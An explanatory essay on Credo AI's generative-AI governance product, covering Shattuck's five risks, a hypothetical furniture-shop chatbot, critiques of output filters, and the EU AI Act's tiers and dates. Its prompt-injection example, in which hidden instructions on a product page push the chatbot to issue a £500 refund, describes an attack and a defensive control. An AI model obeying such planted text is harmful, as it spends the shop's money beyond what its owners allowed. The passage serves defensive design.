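On 11 May 2023, a month after New York adopted its final rules on hiring tools, Credo AI released GenAI Guardrails, a set of features for governing generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. Tools such as ChatGPT run on a large language model (LLM), which writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. These tools are harder to audit than a hiring tool because their outputs don't fall into a short list of outcomes, such as "selected" and "rejected", that an auditor can count.

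### Five risks and three layers

In *Introducing GenAI Guardrails*, Shattuck (2023) announced the product and listed five risks of generative AI. A model can state falsehoods as fluently as facts. It can produce biased or abusive text, or text that conflicts with a company's values, which she called "values-misaligned". It can reproduce personal details or company secrets from its training data. It can also reproduce copyrighted material, which may expose a company that uses it to a legal claim. The fifth risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. The model receives these and its owner's instructions as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's.

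Shattuck divided every generative AI system into infrastructure, model and application layers, and wrote that companies could add controls at each. In the application layer, a company can filter what users type and what the model replies. In the infrastructure layer, it can block the model's access to sensitive data or stop prompts and replies from leaving its network. She gave no example for the model layer, but a company could choose a model that tests well on the task or train one further on approved answers.

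The product included an AI registry, a central list of an organisation's AI uses with their owners and risks, and policy packs for generating text, code and images. Dashboards showed how employees were using generative AI, and a "sandbox" let them experiment with it securely. For the filters, Credo AI's platform connected to other suppliers' engineering tools. One possible partner was Arthur, Shattuck's former employer. In Credo AI's *How Governance and Observability Unblock Generative AI Adoption*, a later webinar without Shattuck, staff from the two companies explained how to build guardrails by combining governance software with a monitoring tool.

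### A customer-service chatbot

When Credo AI released its AI Registry to the wider market in July 2023, Shattuck said that the first step of governance was to see what needed governing. For example, an online furniture shop might want a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to £50. The shop would first enter the chatbot in the registry, with its purpose, its owner, the supplier of the model, the data it can access and the countries where customers will use it.

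The registry software then suggests risks that fit the entry. A chatbot that writes to customers and can spend money should get a longer list of risks than one that drafts replies for staff to check. The table gives a possible control for each of Shattuck's five risks.

| Risk | What could go wrong | Possible control | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False output | The chatbot promises 60 days for returns when the limit is 30 | Supply the current returns policy with each question | Application |
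| Harmful output | It insults an angry customer | Filter its replies | Application |
| Data leak | It repeats an address from an old conversation | Remove personal details before training on conversations | Model |
| Copyright infringement | It copies a magazine's review of a sofa | Choose a model whose supplier will cover copyright claims | Model |
| Prompt injection | A seller's product page contains hidden instructions to issue refunds | Cap refunds in the payment system | Infrastructure |

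The cap on refunds works even if the attack goes undetected. If the model follows the hidden instructions and requests a £500 refund, the payment system refuses it. An attacker could still collect many £50 refunds, so the shop also needs a limit on each customer's total refunds.

*AI Governance 101* (2023), a Credo AI webinar with Shattuck as one of its two speakers, outlined the next steps, in which a company gathers evidence that its controls work, assigns someone to fix any gaps, and watches for changes once the system is in use. The furniture shop might test the chatbot on 200 questions about returns, find 12 wrong answers, and give the customer-service manager a deadline to correct them.

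After release, the shop reads its usage reports. Suppose the chatbot writes 100,000 replies a month, 100 of them abusive. The filter catches 95% of the abusive replies but also blocks 1% of the others. It therefore blocks 95 abusive replies and 999 harmless ones, so about nine in ten blocked replies are harmless. A manager who sees only the total of 1,094 will badly overestimate how many replies are abusive. The total also leaves out the five abusive replies that reached customers. Someone has to read a sample of both blocked and delivered replies before deciding whether to adjust the filter.

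### Adopt or fall behind

Shattuck also argued in the announcement that companies had to adopt generative AI. She compared it to an enormous wave that they would either ride or be crushed by, and wrote that those that found no way to use it would "be left behind". Singh used the same image in Credo AI's press release, so it was the company's message as well as Shattuck's.

The post gives no evidence that slower companies were losing business, and it ends by inviting readers to request a demonstration. Shattuck was selling a product meant to address the risks she described, and companies had the most reason to buy it if they believed both that generative AI was risky and that they could not delay adopting it. A furniture shop could reasonably have waited a year to learn from its competitors' mistakes. Credo AI's listing for a webinar two weeks later, *Building the Guardrails of Generative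 AI* (2023), went further, warning that regulation might come too late and that protection was therefore up to individual companies, "using third-party software". The listing is unsigned, though Shattuck was one of the webinar's three speakers.

A better reason for offering approved tools is that employees may use generative AI whether or not their employer allows it. Credo AI cited a Salesforce study on this point but described the result in two ways. In the webinar with Arthur, it said that 50% of people who used generative AI at work used unapproved tools. In the summary of another webinar, it said that more than 50% of all employees did so. If a quarter of a company's staff use generative AI, the first version means that only one employee in eight uses an unapproved tool. Even that would make a simple ban unreliable, and it supports Shattuck's case for a sandbox and for reports on employees'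 use.

### What filters miss

In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski accept that guardrails are useful because companies can add them without retraining a model, update them separately and apply one set to many uses. But filters run every time someone uses the system, so they need to be fast and cheap, and they mostly look for obvious signs such as banned words or threats. Legal risk more often comes from context. Plausible but wrong medical advice contains no banned words, and neither does a series of polite replies that treats one group of customers worse than another.

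All three work for Luminos.AI, which also sells AI governance services, so they have a commercial interest in persuading companies that filters are not enough. Their objection still holds for the furniture shop. A filter for abusive language would not block a mistaken promise of 60 days for returns. If 1% of the chatbot's replies contain a mistake like this, 1,000 replies a month mislead customers, and a report on blocked replies includes none of them.

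Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of "guardrails". Burt and colleagues use the word for filters, while Credo AI used it for a product that also included a registry, policy packs and dashboards. Those features address part of the objection. A company using the registry has to consider where and how it will use a system, and a policy pack can require steps that no filter performs, such as a review by a lawyer. Limits on access to data can prevent some leaks even when a filter misses them.

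The announcement does not describe how to test whether a system's ordinary answers are correct, which is closer to what Burt and colleagues want. They consider even red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, too narrow, because most customers ask ordinary questions. The webinar's steps for gathering evidence and tracking systems in use come closer to such testing, and Shattuck had recommended testing throughout development in her 2022 talk. But governance software can only record that a test took place and its results, so someone still has to design a good test.

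A small test can also be falsely reassuring. If the shop's staff check 300 randomly chosen replies and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be 1%, because a chatbot with that rate would pass the check about one time in 20. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need to check about 3,000 replies without finding a mistake.

Burt and colleagues advise governance teams to ask what happens when guardrails fail. For the furniture shop, this means deciding in advance whether to honour a mistaken promise and how a customer can reach a person. Shattuck's announcement mainly covers preventing harm, with little on putting it right, although she had earlier written about ways to report errors and challenge decisions.

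### Why good data handling is not enough

In November 2023 Shattuck wrote about how AI governance differs from data protection with Lucía Gamboa and Evi Fuelle, who worked on policy at Credo AI. *Credo AI’s Participation in IAPP Global AI Governance Conference* (Gamboa, Fuelle and Shattuck, 2023) followed a conference run by a professional association for privacy staff, and was written for people who already managed privacy in their organisations. They argued that being "good stewards of data" was necessary but no longer sufficient, and that a company also had to ask what it was using each model for, how the model had been trained, whether it suited the purpose, and who was responsible for it.

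Their clearest example is face recognition. A model developed to unlock phones carries fairly little risk in that use but threatens civil liberties if police use it for surveillance. In both cases, a company could have collected every training photograph lawfully and stored it securely.

The effect of a face recognition model's errors depends on how the model is used. Suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly matches two different faces once in 100,000 comparisons. A thief who picks up a phone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it. If police compare 50,000 people at a railway station with a list of 1,000 suspects, the model makes 50 million comparisons and produces about 500 false matches. A more accurate model would produce fewer, but police would still have to justify watching everyone at the station.

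Gamboa and colleagues also described a hiring system that seems fair when a company tests it alone. The company then connects it to performance reviews that mark people down for behaviour more common in one group. The hiring system learns from the reviews and begins to reject applicants from that group. An assessment of the hiring system before the connection would have missed this, so the company has to reassess its systems whenever it links them.

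The paper recommended keeping a full list of AI uses, checking models and data, testing throughout a system's life, adapting to laws and standards, and seeking certification. These recommendations closely matched what Credo AI sold. The paper's argument for reviewing each use is convincing, but all its examples are hypothetical, and it included no measurements to support the claim that risks can grow "exponentially" as systems interact. It also separated AI governance from data protection too sharply. The GDPR already requires an impact assessment before a company uses personal data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk, and the assessment must consider the purpose of that use.

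### The EU AI Act

A month later, on 8 December 2023, EU institutions reached political agreement on the AI Act, which also regulates AI mainly by its use. Shattuck, Fuelle and Gamboa spoke at a briefing on 13 December, Credo AI's *EU AI Act Update* (2023). In its summary, the company stressed that the law would reach beyond Europe, to any business that sold an AI system in the EU or whose system produced results used there. It advised companies to start setting up risk and quality management at once. Credo AI also sold features modelled on the Act's articles on risk and quality management. The listing for the briefing includes no statements by Shattuck.

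The Act has four broad tiers:

- Banned uses include social scoring and, with some exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places.
- High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. Suppliers must manage risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it.
- Some other uses carry a duty of openness. For example, people must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot.
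- The remaining uses, such as spam filters, have few or no new obligations.

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. The furniture shop's chatbot would normally fall under the duty of openness. If the shop used the same model to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, that use would be high-risk. The risk level of face recognition also depends on its use, and the Act does not treat unlocking a phone as high-risk. The tiers therefore support the argument Gamboa and colleagues made the month before. They also give companies a practical reason to keep a registry, because a company needs a list of its uses to work out its duties.

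The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans began to apply in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. The duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot followed on 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were originally due to apply on the same date, and those for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, in a package of amendments known as the omnibus. A company with a high-risk system would need to check the final text of the amendments before relying on either set of dates.

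### Letting low-risk uses go ahead

Shattuck also discussed the Act in September 2024 with Maribel Lopez, a technology analyst, in *Responsible Ai and Governance with Credo AI*, an episode of the AI with Maribel Lopez podcast. According to the podcast's summary, Shattuck said that companies could not remove every risk, and that a good strategy would leave room for low-risk uses. This advice is more measured than her warning about the wave. Such a strategy lets a company approve some uses quickly and leaves reviewers more time for the systems that could do the most harm.

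It is hard to decide which uses are low-risk. If the furniture shop approves low-risk projects in two days but takes six weeks to review the rest, project owners have a good reason to describe their projects as low-risk. The shop could ask someone outside each project to check a sample of these descriptions, but that would use some of the time it hoped to save.

A use can also become riskier after approval. The chatbot might start by giving out opening hours and be allowed to issue refunds six months later. If nobody updates the registry, it will still be listed as low-risk. Requiring another review whenever a use gains new access to money or personal data would catch this change, provided that the engineers report it or the registry connects to their tools.

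### Partners and the move to Google

Credo AI had begun to build such connections. VentureBeat's *Credo AI’s Integrations Hub automates governance for AI projects* describes software that collects information directly from the systems companies use to build and manage AI, so staff do not have to upload all the documents themselves. This should make a registry more complete, though it would not detect an employee pasting customer data into a public chatbot.

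Shattuck was still head of product on 15 July 2025, when Panigrahy (2025) quoted her in *Credo AI Launches the Largest Partner Program Operationalizing AI Governance for Enterprises*. She said Credo AI wanted to fit governance into customers' existing development work and was "building the trustworthy AI stack" with its partners. The partners included Microsoft, Databricks and IBM. IBM was working with Credo AI on ready-made compliance content for watsonx.governance, the successor to Shattuck's old product, OpenScale.

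Panigrahy also told consulting firms that each dollar of Credo AI software led to $10 to $15 of services, such as registering AI uses and changing how staff work. The figure comes from a sales pitch to partners and may be too high, but it suggests that software is only a small part of the work of governance.

Credo AI was advertising for a head of product by 27 October 2025, according to Open To Work Remote's *Head of Product at Credo AI* (2025). The company wanted someone to lead a change from software that guides people through governance tasks to AI agents that do many of those tasks for them. The advertisement does not mention Shattuck, but it is consistent with her leaving between July and October 2025.

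A copy of Shattuck's profile on The Org, saved in March 2026, lists her as a senior product manager for AI data and governance at Google. It gives no start date and quotes neither Google nor Shattuck. It describes the work as "AI asset management and responsible development". Asset management in this field usually means keeping track of models and datasets, so the job may have something in common with the registry at Credo AI, but the profile does not name a product.
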